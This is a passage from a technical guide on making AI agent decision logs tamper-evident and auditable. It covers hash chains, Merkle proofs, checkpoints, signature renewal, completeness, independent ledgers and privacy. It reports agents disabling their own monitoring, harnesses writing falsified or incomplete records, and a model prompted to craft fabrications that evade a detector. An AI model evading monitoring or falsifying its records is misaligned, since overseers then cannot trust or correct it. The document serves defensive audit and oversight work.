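A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records individually, then hashing the results in pairs, and repeating the process until one hash remains. This final hash is called the root, and it serves as the checkpoint. Here is the tree for eight records, with R-204 in third place:

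```
                    root
             /                \
         L1-4                  L5-8
        /    \                /    \
    L1-2      L3-4        L5-6      L7-8
    /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
  L1    L2  L3    L4    L5    L6  L7    L8
            |
          R-204
```

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For R-204, the retailer gives the auditor the record and three hashes: L4, L1-2 and L5-8. The auditor then calculates:

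```
H(R-204)       = L3
H(L3   || L4)   = L3-4
H(L1-2 || L3-4) = L1-4
H(L1-4 || L5-8) = root
```

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the log contained R-204 in exactly this form when the retailer issued the checkpoint. The auditor does not need to read any other record to check this.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to an inclusion proof. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so a proof for a record in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Zhang's proofs for a log of 10,000 entries took 448 bytes, which is 14 hashes.

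A consistency proof shows that a later log still begins with the whole of an earlier one. Suppose the auditor received a checkpoint after four records, with root L1-4, and another after eight. The retailer supplies L5-8, and the auditor checks that H(L1-4 ‖ L5-8) equals the second root. If somebody had edited R-204 between the two checkpoints, the retailer could find no value for L5-8 that passed this check.

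The proof is slightly longer if the first checkpoint came after six records, when the root was H(L1-4 ‖ L5-6). The retailer supplies L1-4, L5-6 and L7-8. The auditor uses the first two to reproduce the old root and all three to reproduce the new one.

The checkpoint should include the number of records here too, to distinguish between logs that have the same root. Some programs fill an incomplete tree by copying the last hash, so a log of seven records has the same root as a log of eight in which the last record appears twice.

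Crosby and Wallach showed in 2009 how to use trees to build logs that expose tampering. According to Zhang, their proofs took only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has since applied the method to billions of certificates.

### Signatures and trusted timestamps

An unsigned checkpoint doesn't show who issued it. If the auditor produced a root that didn't match the retailer's log, the retailer could say the auditor had invented it. To prevent this, the retailer digitally signs the checkpoint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

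Some systems use a code that is based on a shared secret and needs less computation, as Kodathala does for receipts. Anyone who knows the secret can both check a code and forge one. Such a code is fine between two of the retailer's own machines, but it can't be used to settle a dispute between the retailer and someone who shares its secret.

Signing records does little to stop the signer from altering them later. Nian and colleagues rank the integrity of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. A log can reach the top level even if the retailer holds the only key and could rewrite the log and sign it again. In a dispute with the retailer, a checkpoint held by somebody else matters more than a signature on every record.

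Signatures don't establish the date either, because the retailer can set its clock to any time. An outside service called a timestamp authority can supply a date. The retailer sends it the hash of a checkpoint, and the authority adds the time and signs both without seeing the records. A timestamp from the evening of 12 May would show that the R-204 record existed by then, so nobody could have written it in response to a later complaint. It would not show that the gate made its ruling at 10:14 or that the recorded inputs were correct.

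Racioppi plans to use ordinary timestamps at first and "qualified" timestamps later. Approved providers issue qualified timestamps under EU law, and these carry a legal presumption of integrity. Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi reports a plan for measuring it but no results.

### Which alterations each method detects

A dishonest operator could also keep two logs. The retailer could show its auditor a log with the true R-204 and the customer's lawyer one with the altered version. Each log would have a valid chain and valid signatures. The auditor and the lawyer would discover the deception only by comparing checkpoints.

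| Alteration | Does a hash chain alone detect it? | What detects it more reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | Only if the editor doesn't rebuild the later hashes | An outside checkpoint that covers the record |
| Deleting a record from the middle | Only if the editor doesn't rebuild the later hashes | An outside checkpoint that covers the record |
| Reordering records | Only if the editor doesn't rebuild the later hashes | An outside checkpoint that covers them |
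| Cutting off the latest records | No | An outside checkpoint that covers them and gives the number of records |
| Rewriting the whole log | No | An outside checkpoint from before the rewrite |
| Showing different logs to different readers | No | Comparing the readers' checkpoints, or publishing them in one place |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested most of these alterations on a working prototype. Their recorder links events in a hash chain and groups every 100 into a batch with its own Merkle tree. It then links each batch to the one before:

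Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Mₜ is the Merkle root of batch t, and Rₜ is its checkpoint. If someone removes a whole batch, the next checkpoint no longer fits the one before it. The recorder publishes each Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

The researchers altered a log of 10,000 invented events at ten positions, including the last two. They started with a plain log and added one layer of protection at a time.

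| Alteration | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain did not detect edits or deletions at the last event, because no later event existed to expose them. The tests must have left the other hashes unchanged, because a rebuilt chain would have passed wherever the change was made. The Merkle batches caught the change to the last event partly because 10,000 events exactly fill 100 batches. An event in an unfinished batch would not yet have had a root to protect it.

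The test with two versions most closely resembles an engineer rewriting the log, because the false version was internally consistent and only the published checkpoints exposed it. The perfect scores follow from how hashes work, so repeating the test thousands of times would add little. Bindschaedler and colleagues list several problems that seem more likely to defeat such a system in practice, including badly managed keys and late checkpoints, but they didn't test these.

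### What the protection costs

The same researchers measured the overhead of each layer. They generated sequences of up to 10,000 tool calls of eight kinds, such as database queries and approvals, and ran each configuration 30 times on one Apple computer. The third column below gives the time within which the recorder handled 99% of events.

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99% of events within | Bytes per event |
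|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| More detailed record in a compact format | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| Hash chain added | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| Merkle batches added | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Blockchain checkpoints added | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds (µs) in total, although Bindschaedler and colleagues write that it "adds" this much. It took about 27 µs longer than a plain log, which took 20.3 µs, and about 42 µs longer than the same detailed record without protection. Both increases are negligible beside a call to a language model, which usually takes seconds.

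The long delays affect one event in a hundred, when the recorder closes a batch and prepares the checkpoint. A live system could do this work in the background. The 30 ms figure excludes the time to send the checkpoint over the network.

The protected record is nearly twice the size of the plain one. Of the 240 extra bytes, 204 come from recording more detail and 36 from the hashes and batch data. The extra detail made searching easier. In an invented incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, one of them relevant, while a search by field in the detailed records returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the incident and wrote both searches, so real investigators may see a smaller benefit.

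Most of these events were synthetic. When the researchers replayed 38 events from five real coding sessions, the full system added about 14 µs to the median.

Saving records durably can take far longer than hashing them. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reports medians of 39 to 56 µs for writing a hash-chained record in memory. In a real product that saved its records to a database, the median was 6.34 ms, more than a hundred times as long, though this is based on only 20 writes. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 ms for its whole process of checking and recording an action, including 0.8 ms to seal the record with a Merkle hash.

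In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues measured 1,000 consecutive calls through the Aegis gate. The median time was 8.3 ms, and 95% of calls took no more than 14.7 ms. Besides integrity protection, these times include sending the call to the gate, scanning its arguments and evaluating the policy. A retailer with a gate already has most of this delay, so the figures are a poor guide to how much time a hash chain would add.

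Signing records also takes little computing time. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a median of 23 µs to sign a short message with Ed25519, a common signature method, and 67 µs to check the signature. At that speed an operator could sign every record, so computing time is a poor reason to leave a decision log unprotected. The harder choices are when to issue checkpoints and who should hold them.

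### How often to issue a checkpoint

Anyone who controls the log can still alter records written since the last checkpoint. The gate recorded R-204 at 10:14, so if the retailer issues a checkpoint every midnight, the engineer has almost 14 hours to change the record and rebuild the few links that follow. The midnight checkpoint would then protect the false version. With hourly checkpoints, he would have 46 minutes.

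Schneier and Kelsey wrote in 1999 that once an attacker controls the machine that writes a log, nobody can guarantee that new entries are true, although it is still possible to protect earlier ones. More frequent checkpoints protect more of the entries written before the takeover.

If a system closes a batch after a fixed number of events, the average exposure is easy to estimate:

maximum exposure ≈ events per batch × average time between events

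Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated this for one event per second, along with the cost of publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events. They compared Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a cheaper network built on top of it.

| Events per batch | Exposure | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
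| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar figures combine measurements from 100 test transactions with assumed prices, so only the proportions are likely to last. The exposure times also depend on how busy the system is. A refund desk with 200 rulings a day would take half a day to fill a batch of 100, so the retailer should also close batches at fixed times.

A dishonest operator could delay a checkpoint to gain time to alter records. The auditor should therefore know when to expect each checkpoint and ask about any that doesn't arrive. If the retailer sends one every hour, even when there are no new records, it can't explain a missing checkpoint by saying there was nothing to record.

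Few operators need a blockchain to protect records against later alteration. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest a timestamp authority or a public log where the parties can agree on one in advance. They recommend a blockchain for organisations with no intermediary that they all trust. Even with a blockchain, a reader has to know which account belongs to the operator and has to get the record and its proof from the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the alternatives against their own system.

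For R-204, the retailer could send checkpoints to its auditor and include the record's hash in the refusal email to the customer. The customer would then have evidence about her case from the moment of refusal, at almost no cost. If the retailer later produced a record with a different hash, she could show that it was not the original. Neither measure would reveal an event that the gate never recorded.

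### When records outlive their signatures

Suppose the retailer has to produce R-204 ten years from now. By then, somebody may be able to calculate a private key from its public key. That person could forge a checkpoint from May 2026, or a timestamp to go with it, so a genuine signature would no longer prove anything by itself. The hashes should last longer, because quantum computers are expected to threaten today's common signature methods far more than they threaten SHA-256.

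The retailer can renew its evidence before the old signature method fails:

1. Collect the checkpoint, its signature, its timestamp, and the certificates that show whose keys they were.
2. Hash all of this together with a hash function that is still sound.
3. Obtain a new timestamp on the result from an authority that uses a stronger signature method.
4. Keep the old material with the new timestamp, and repeat the process when the newer method begins to age.

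A reader in 2036 would check the new timestamp first. It shows that the old signature and timestamp existed before anyone could forge them, so the reader can still rely on them. A renewal made after the old method has failed is much weaker evidence, because the material may already include a forgery.

The renewal has to cover the old timestamp as well as the latest root, because the old timestamp holds the evidence that R-204 existed on 12 May. A new timestamp on the latest root alone would show only that the log existed on the day of renewal. The retailer can put thousands of old checkpoints and their timestamps into one Merkle tree and renew them all with a single new timestamp. If the hash function is weakening, the retailer has to hash the original records again with a stronger function, because a new timestamp on the old hashes would not rule out a substituted record.

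The time available for renewal may be shorter than it seemed a few weeks ago. In October 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), its final plan for replacing signature methods that quantum computers could break. The plan deprecates the two main families, RSA and elliptic curves, after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). NIST will disallow them after 2035, and US federal agencies have an earlier milestone of 2031 for signatures (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

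On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day, NIST (2026) said in its *Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it remains confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organisations to move to them faster, starting with high-risk systems. NIST named no weakened method, as Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, but it promised a faster timetable soon. An operator should therefore plan for 2030 at the latest, without assuming that date is safe.

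Specialists disagree about which methods are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, studied the list of methods that the US National Security Agency told operators to look for and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include P-256 and the curve behind Ed25519, which Aegis and ATI use to sign their records. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured the larger keys that the new advice allows. The agency's public wording doesn't settle the question, but renewing signatures takes little effort and can't be done properly after a curve is broken, so an operator with signatures on 256-bit curves has good reason to renew them now.

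As a replacement, Valsorda recommends ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, with RSA-3072 or the larger curve P-384 as a temporary measure. ML-DSA belongs to a family of methods examined in Anthropic's AI-generated research in November 2026. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), that result has little immediate practical relevance, and NIST had assessed it before issuing its statement of confidence.

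The smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, according to slides by Regenscheid (2026) of NIST, while an Ed25519 signature takes 64. If a record is 512 bytes, signing it with ML-DSA would add almost five times its size. Signing one checkpoint for every 100 records adds about 24 bytes per record, and the Merkle tree extends the signature's protection to each record.

The operator also needs to be able to change methods without interrupting its service, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility. For a log, this starts with naming the methods in every checkpoint:

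```
{
  "log": "refund-gate",
  "records": 48210,
  "root": "9f3a...",
  "hash_method": "SHA-256",
  "issued_at": "2026-05-12T11:00:00Z",
  "signature_method": "ML-DSA-44",
  "key_id": "refund-log-2026",
  "renews": null
}
```

If NIST withdraws a method, the retailer can then search for every checkpoint that depends on it and renew those first.

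## Checking that the record is complete and true

If someone changed the R-204 record afterwards, the customer can show this with the hash in the refusal email. The hash doesn't help her if the gate never stored a record or stored a false one. A log is complete if it contains every event that belongs in it. No hash can establish this, because a hash covers only the entries that exist. Bindschaedler and colleagues guarantee the integrity of the events their recorder receives, but not that every event reaches it.

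### Decisions that vanish from an intact log

A log can lose events by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy gate that stores its decisions as a hash chain in a database. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the database lost seven decisions that clients had already received, with at least one lost in every run. All the chains still passed their checks because only the newest entries were missing. If one of those decisions had allowed a refund, the agent could have paid it and an auditor would have found no sign of the decision.

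In its normal setting, the gate prevents this loss by saving each decision to disk before it answers. If it can't save the decision, it doesn't give one. Shaw then tested the gate and the services it depends on with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and a full disk. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that a client received was in the chain exactly once. Saving the record slows the gate, taking about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One organisation's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions per second, which would be plenty for a refund desk with 200 rulings a day.

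Some operators prefer to let an agent keep acting while the gate is down. When they do, Shaw's client software stores a marker for each action that ran without a ruling, so the gap is at least visible.

The log can also contain decisions that nobody acted on. In the same 70 runs, 287 requests received no answer although the gate had recorded a decision, and 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A cautious client would already have refused those actions, so a recorded permission does not prove that the action took place.

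Shaw ran all the tests on one laptop and assumed that the operator was honest and that every action went through the gate. If an agent pays a refund by another route, the gate won't record it, even if it saves every decision it makes.

### Making a claim that someone can check

Missing records matter most when an operator makes a general claim, such as "a manager approves every large refund". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an auditor needs to check such a claim. It takes Nian and colleagues' test of whether a single action complied with a policy and extends it to claims about many actions.

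Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if four things are settled before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records the auditor can obtain and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. The idea comes from accountancy, where an auditor asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained before testing a statement.

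For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is that something was missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records cover every action in scope and that each action complied.
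- **Undecidable:** the evidence establishes neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

A claim about a month of actions, unlike a single rule, can be impossible to decide even if every stored record has all its fields, because some actions may have no record.

### One claim about emails in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside the firm. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", without specifying a policy, period or set of records. Zhao and colleagues narrow this to the claim that whenever the agent emailed an attachment to someone outside the firm in March 2026, it complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

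Under P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

The auditor has three logs, one written by the agent, one by the authorisation server, and one by the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through. The evidence differs in each state.

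| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on an email's recipient and attachment, and a person approved the grant first | This email complied |
| C | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the authorisation server's complete log has no grant for it | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
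| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The configuration in State A shows what the agent could do, but not what it did in March. In State B, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later, so that email was approved before it was delivered. The auditor would have to match every other delivery in March to an earlier approval before supporting the claim.

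In State C, the verdict is that the email broke the policy, because P-7 requires a grant from the authorisation server and a confirmation recorded by the agent's own software is not a grant. The user may well have clicked to confirm the email and wanted to send it. The verdict doesn't establish what the user intended or who is legally responsible.

In State D, the lost log may have contained a valid grant, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. The auditor can still criticise the firm for losing the log. In State E, the agent may have sent the fourth email outside its logged route, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell whether the agent was the sender.

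The case illustrates the method, but Zhao and colleagues did not run an agent or test how well the method works in practice. A proper test would plant known violations, remove some of the records, and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict and how long they take.

### Two histories that leave the same records

Suppose the agent's log for March lists two emails, a and b, and a person approved both. The agent may have sent only these two, or it may also have sent c without approval and left it out of the log. The claim that a person approved every email the agent sent in March is true in the first case and false in the second, but the log is the same in both.

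Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that the log alone can't confirm the claim. Let r(w) be the records that a history w leaves behind, and let V be the auditor's rule, which sees only the records. Then:

r(w₁) = r(w₂) ⟹ V(r(w₁)) = V(r(w₂))

The rule has to give the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the second and "contradicted" for the first, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues call a rule sound if it never gives a wrong verdict.

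A hash chain, a signature or an outside checkpoint of the agent's log can't distinguish the two histories, because the agent would sign the same two entries in both and the checkpoint would match both times. Likewise, if only the agent's software records approvals, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved anything.

The proof relies on a simplified model with four assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log. It may leave out an action but never invents one.
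- Independent writers, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder.
- A complete log contains every event of its kind for the period.

Under these assumptions, one unapproved email is enough to refute the claim. If the gateway recorded c as the agent's email and the complete grant log has no grant for it, the claim is false in every history that could have produced these records. The auditor does not need to know how many other emails the agent sent or whether they were approved.

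Supporting a claim that no violation occurred is harder, because the auditor has to rule out violations that left no trace in the audited party's own records. This requires outside evidence that would have revealed any such violation, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. The auditor compares the gateway's log with the agent's to find emails that the agent failed to record and entries for emails that were never sent.

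The assumption that the agent never invents an action is doubtful, because software can write false entries as easily as omit true ones. In State C, the gateway confirms that somebody sent the email, but the auditor relies on the agent's own log to identify the agent as the sender.

The standard of proof is also very high, because a sound rule may never be wrong. Professional auditors work from samples and accept some risk of error, an approach Zhao and colleagues leave aside. If past comparisons with the gateway found no gaps, an agent's log for March is reasonable evidence that it behaved well that month. The proof shows only that the log alone can't establish this with certainty.

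### Gaps and falsehoods in real agent logs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in working harnesses, the programs that call tools on a language model's behalf and usually also record what happened. In court, hearsay is roughly a second-hand statement offered as proof. Dai and colleagues use the term for a record supported only by its writer's own account.

They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None had one. Three kept an audit log that the software only added to, and the other 13 had no such log. A language model made these judgements and had to quote the lines of code behind each one. A model from another company also found no record that an outsider could check and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, but no person rechecked the answers to this question.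 The sample excludes products whose code is not public.

Next, they gave a harness called aider a hash chain over its own record and made it write a false record in 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider omitted the model's reply, and in the other 14 it recorded a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs because aider had computed it over the false record.

They also found gaps that nobody had introduced deliberately. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs of unmodified SWE-agent with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the records, and 19 of the 28 records were incomplete. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls and 14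 had an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers could not explain the other two.

SWE-agent never carried out the calls it refused, so their absence from the record may not matter to a reviewer who wants to know what changed on the computer. But a reviewer who wants to know what the model tried to do would get an incomplete answer from a record that looks complete. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 had gaps or wrong labels that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent wrote 31 of these, aider wrote two, and the other three harnesses wrote none.

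### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record without outside evidence. They ran the five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, twice each, and gave the 140 records to three language models. The models correctly named the fault the agent had been fixing in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the finished code. Groups of five people each read one record per task, and the majority was right for 11 of the 14 tasks.

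The researchers then copied 115 records and introduced one omission, rewrite or fabrication into each copy. They gave readers the originals and the altered copies separately and asked whether each one had been altered. Three people judged each copy, and the majority decided the human verdict.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
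| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged many unaltered records. If 10 of an operator's 1,000 records had been altered, Gemini would, at these rates, flag eight or nine of them along with about 413 unaltered records. Claude would flag about five altered records and 52 unaltered ones. With either model, most of the flagged records would be unaltered.

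The alterations were fairly careful. The researchers had improved their script until Claude, shown both versions side by side, could pick the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers would probably catch clumsier changes more often. Because the researchers tuned the script against Claude, the comparison between models may also be slightly unfair.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected honest records more often (11 of 14) than those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Both models did better on the fabricated sentence, which Claude caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened, Claude repeated the fabricated sentence as the agent's own report every time. An operator who uses a model to summarise logs should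 therefore ask it separately whether anything in them looks wrong.

The models also overrated their evidence. They labelled each passage they cited by whether anything besides the agent's own words backed it up. The share they labelled as backed up was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical check of who wrote each passage could confirm.

### Comparing the record with a second one

An independent record describes the same events but comes from a party that the audited system doesn't control. Dai and colleagues built one, which they call a ledger, and compared it with the harness's record in four steps:

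1. A program between the harness and the model stores every request and reply. Another log stores each process that starts on the computer and each file that changes.
2. A script divides the harness's record into separate messages, tool arguments and tool results.
3. The script looks for items that are in the ledger but missing from the record. These are omissions.
4. It then looks for items in the record that have no match in the ledger. These are fabrications or rewrites.

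In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs. They used three harnesses with GPT-5.5 and gave the script one record at a time. It reported 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It reported missing items in 15 of them, but these were real gaps in SWE-agent's records.

A check that is too lenient to find anything would also raise no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, and the script flagged all 199. When they later added two more harnesses under the same rules, the script reported 52 of 56 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 56 clean records. The count of 52 reflects a correction, made after the runs, to how the script read one harness's database.

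An earlier test shows why the rules should be fixed before anyone reads the test records. The script detected 109 of 115 alterations and flagged only one clean record, but the researchers had added some exemptions after reading the records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the script would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records.

The researchers also asked a model that had been given the rules to add 100 fabrications designed to escape detection. The original check caught 65. After the first 50 attempts, they wrote a stricter rule, which caught all 50 fabrications in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

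The readers' results and the figure of 64 out of 66 come from different runs. On the 115 altered records that the readers saw, the comparison found 98 alterations, but it also used the originals there. The gap between the comparison and the readers is still large, and it comes from having a second record to check against rather than from better reading. On those runs, giving the models the ledger as well changed the rate at which they named the fault by two points or less. Nobody tested whether the ledger would help them find more alterations.

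This kind of check adds little overhead for what it provides. The program in the middle added about a millisecond per call, and the ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks. The researchers' version used 2.78 times as much because some harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. The main uncertainty is how well the results apply to other work. All 14 tasks were programming tasks with a seven-minute limit, and a refund agent that works with several companies' systems has more places where events can go unrecorded.

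### Where to keep independent records, and what they miss

An independent record should come from a system that the agent can't change. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an OpenAI report from that October on two incidents in which agents weakened the company's internal monitoring during routine coding work. Many operators already have suitable systems, because an agent's actions usually have to go through someone else's software to take effect.

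| Writer | What its log can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Which emails left, to whom, and with which attachments | Messages sent by another route, or who used a shared account |
| Authorisation server | Which action a signed-in person approved, and when | What the person understood, or whether the action then took place |
| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and what the model replied | What the tools did afterwards, or whether the information sent was true |

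Actions that bypass the recorder are the hardest to deal with. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design for recording multi-agent systems in which each recorder numbers the events on its channel, so a missing number exposes an omission. But an action on a channel with no recorder gets no number, so its absence leaves no gap in the sequence. The operator therefore also has to block unrecorded channels. Dai and colleagues did this in their cleanest test by cutting off every network connection except the one through their recorder.

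An independent record can still preserve false inputs. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had a harness rewrite failed test results as passes before the model saw them. The copy of the model's messages then contained the same false results as the harness's record, and the provider's copy would have too. But the ledger also recorded whether each test program had ended in failure, which exposed the changes in all 11 runs where they occurred, with no false alarms in 14 runs with unaltered results. An operator therefore needs a record from closer to an input's source to check whether the input is true.

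An auditor can use a log to confirm that an approval covered an action, but no log can establish what the approver understood. The auditor would have to interview her to find out whether she had looked at the case. Zhao and colleagues warn that requiring people to approve every action separately may encourage them to accept whatever the machine proposes. Approval for a clearly defined batch is just as easy to check afterwards and leaves the approver with fewer decisions to think about.

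How independent a record is also depends on who is using it. Zhao and colleagues count a gateway run by another team at the same firm as independent, which is good enough for a manager who wants to check the firm's agent. A customer in dispute with the firm has less reason to trust that gateway, since both teams answer to the same management. A record from another company would serve her better. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs in their cleanest test, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so an operator should find out what its provider keeps before relying on those copies.

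### Checking R-204

The head of the refund desk can test the main statements in the R-204 record against other people's records.

| Statement in the record | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| The agent proposed a refund of €1,800 on order 84417 | The model provider's copy of the agent's reply |
| The gate last read the fraud flag on 9 May, when it was open | The fraud team's log of requests for the flag |
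| Nobody called the refund tool | The payment provider's list of refunds |

If all three agree, the record is probably true. The evidence for the flag is indirect, because nothing outside the gate recorded which value it used at 10:14 on 12 May. The fraud team's log can show that the gate received "open" on 9 May and did not request the flag again, which makes it very likely that the gate still had that value three days later.

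To check for missing records, she can compare the agent's proposals in the provider's copies with the gate's rulings for the same month. If a proposal has no ruling, either the gate lost a record or the proposal never reached the gate. If a payment has no ruling, the agent may have bypassed the gate.

The retailer might also want to claim that a manager approved every refund above €500 in May before it was paid. R-204 is irrelevant to this claim because the gate refused it. One payment above €500 with no grant in a complete approval log would contradict the claim. To support the claim, the auditor would need a list of every refund. The payment provider's list may not be enough, because it would omit any refunds given as store credit. If the retailer gives such refunds, it should either limit its claim to card refunds or find an independent record of the credits.

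## Privacy, retention and the side effects of recording

Every record that helps to check R-204 also holds information about the customer. The gate's record alone shows that the retailer suspected her of fraud, which order the refund was for and how much money was at stake. She needs these details to contest the refusal, but once the dispute is over, she may want the retailer to delete them, especially the record of the suspicion, which the fraud team has dropped.

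The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion is awkward in a chained log, because removing R-204 breaks the links after it and looks just like tampering. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, describes the same problem in blockchains and does not accept the choice of technology as an excuse for breaking the law. Parts of the guidelines do not apply to a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as the retailer would, but the EDPB still expects the organisation to assess whether it needs the chain.

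The usual solution is to keep the personal data in a separate store, where the retailer can delete them, and to put only a value derived from them in the chain.

### Storing a hash in place of the data

A plain hash hides a value only if nobody can guess it. The fraud flag is either "open" or "closed", so anyone who sees its hash can hash both words and compare. Refund amounts up to €10,000 are hardly better protected, because there are only a million possible amounts, counted in cents, and an ordinary computer can try them all in about a second.

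The remedy is to add a secret random number, called a salt, before hashing:

c = H(r ‖ v)

Here v is the value, r is the salt and c is what goes into the log. If r has 128 random bits, nobody can try all the possibilities. This makes c a cryptographic commitment. The retailer can later reveal r and v to show what it recorded, but it can't substitute a different value, and nobody can learn anything about v from c alone.

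Each field needs its own salt. Hashing every field with one secret key would be easier for the retailer to manage, but every open flag would then produce the same hash, so someone who learned one customer's flag could read the flags of all the others.

While the retailer keeps r and v, a reviewer can read the flag, check it against the log and contest the ruling as before. After the retailer deletes both, the chain still passes its checks, but nobody can tell whether the flag was open, so rule F becomes undecidable. A copy of v from elsewhere doesn't help much, because nobody can match it to c without r. The retailer could therefore send r and v to the customer with the refusal, so that she has the evidence and can decide how long to keep it.

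In the Decision Event Schema, Solozobov recommends hashing by default for inputs that contain personal data, and encryption for inputs that an auditor may need to read later. The inputs to a refusal should be encrypted, because a reviewer can't find a stale flag without reading them.

### Encrypting the data and destroying the key

Destroying every copy of an encryption key makes the data unreadable everywhere, including in backups the retailer has forgotten. The hash chain stays valid if its hashes were computed from the encrypted data. Solozobov suggests a separate key for each person, so that an operator can erase one customer's data without affecting anyone else's.

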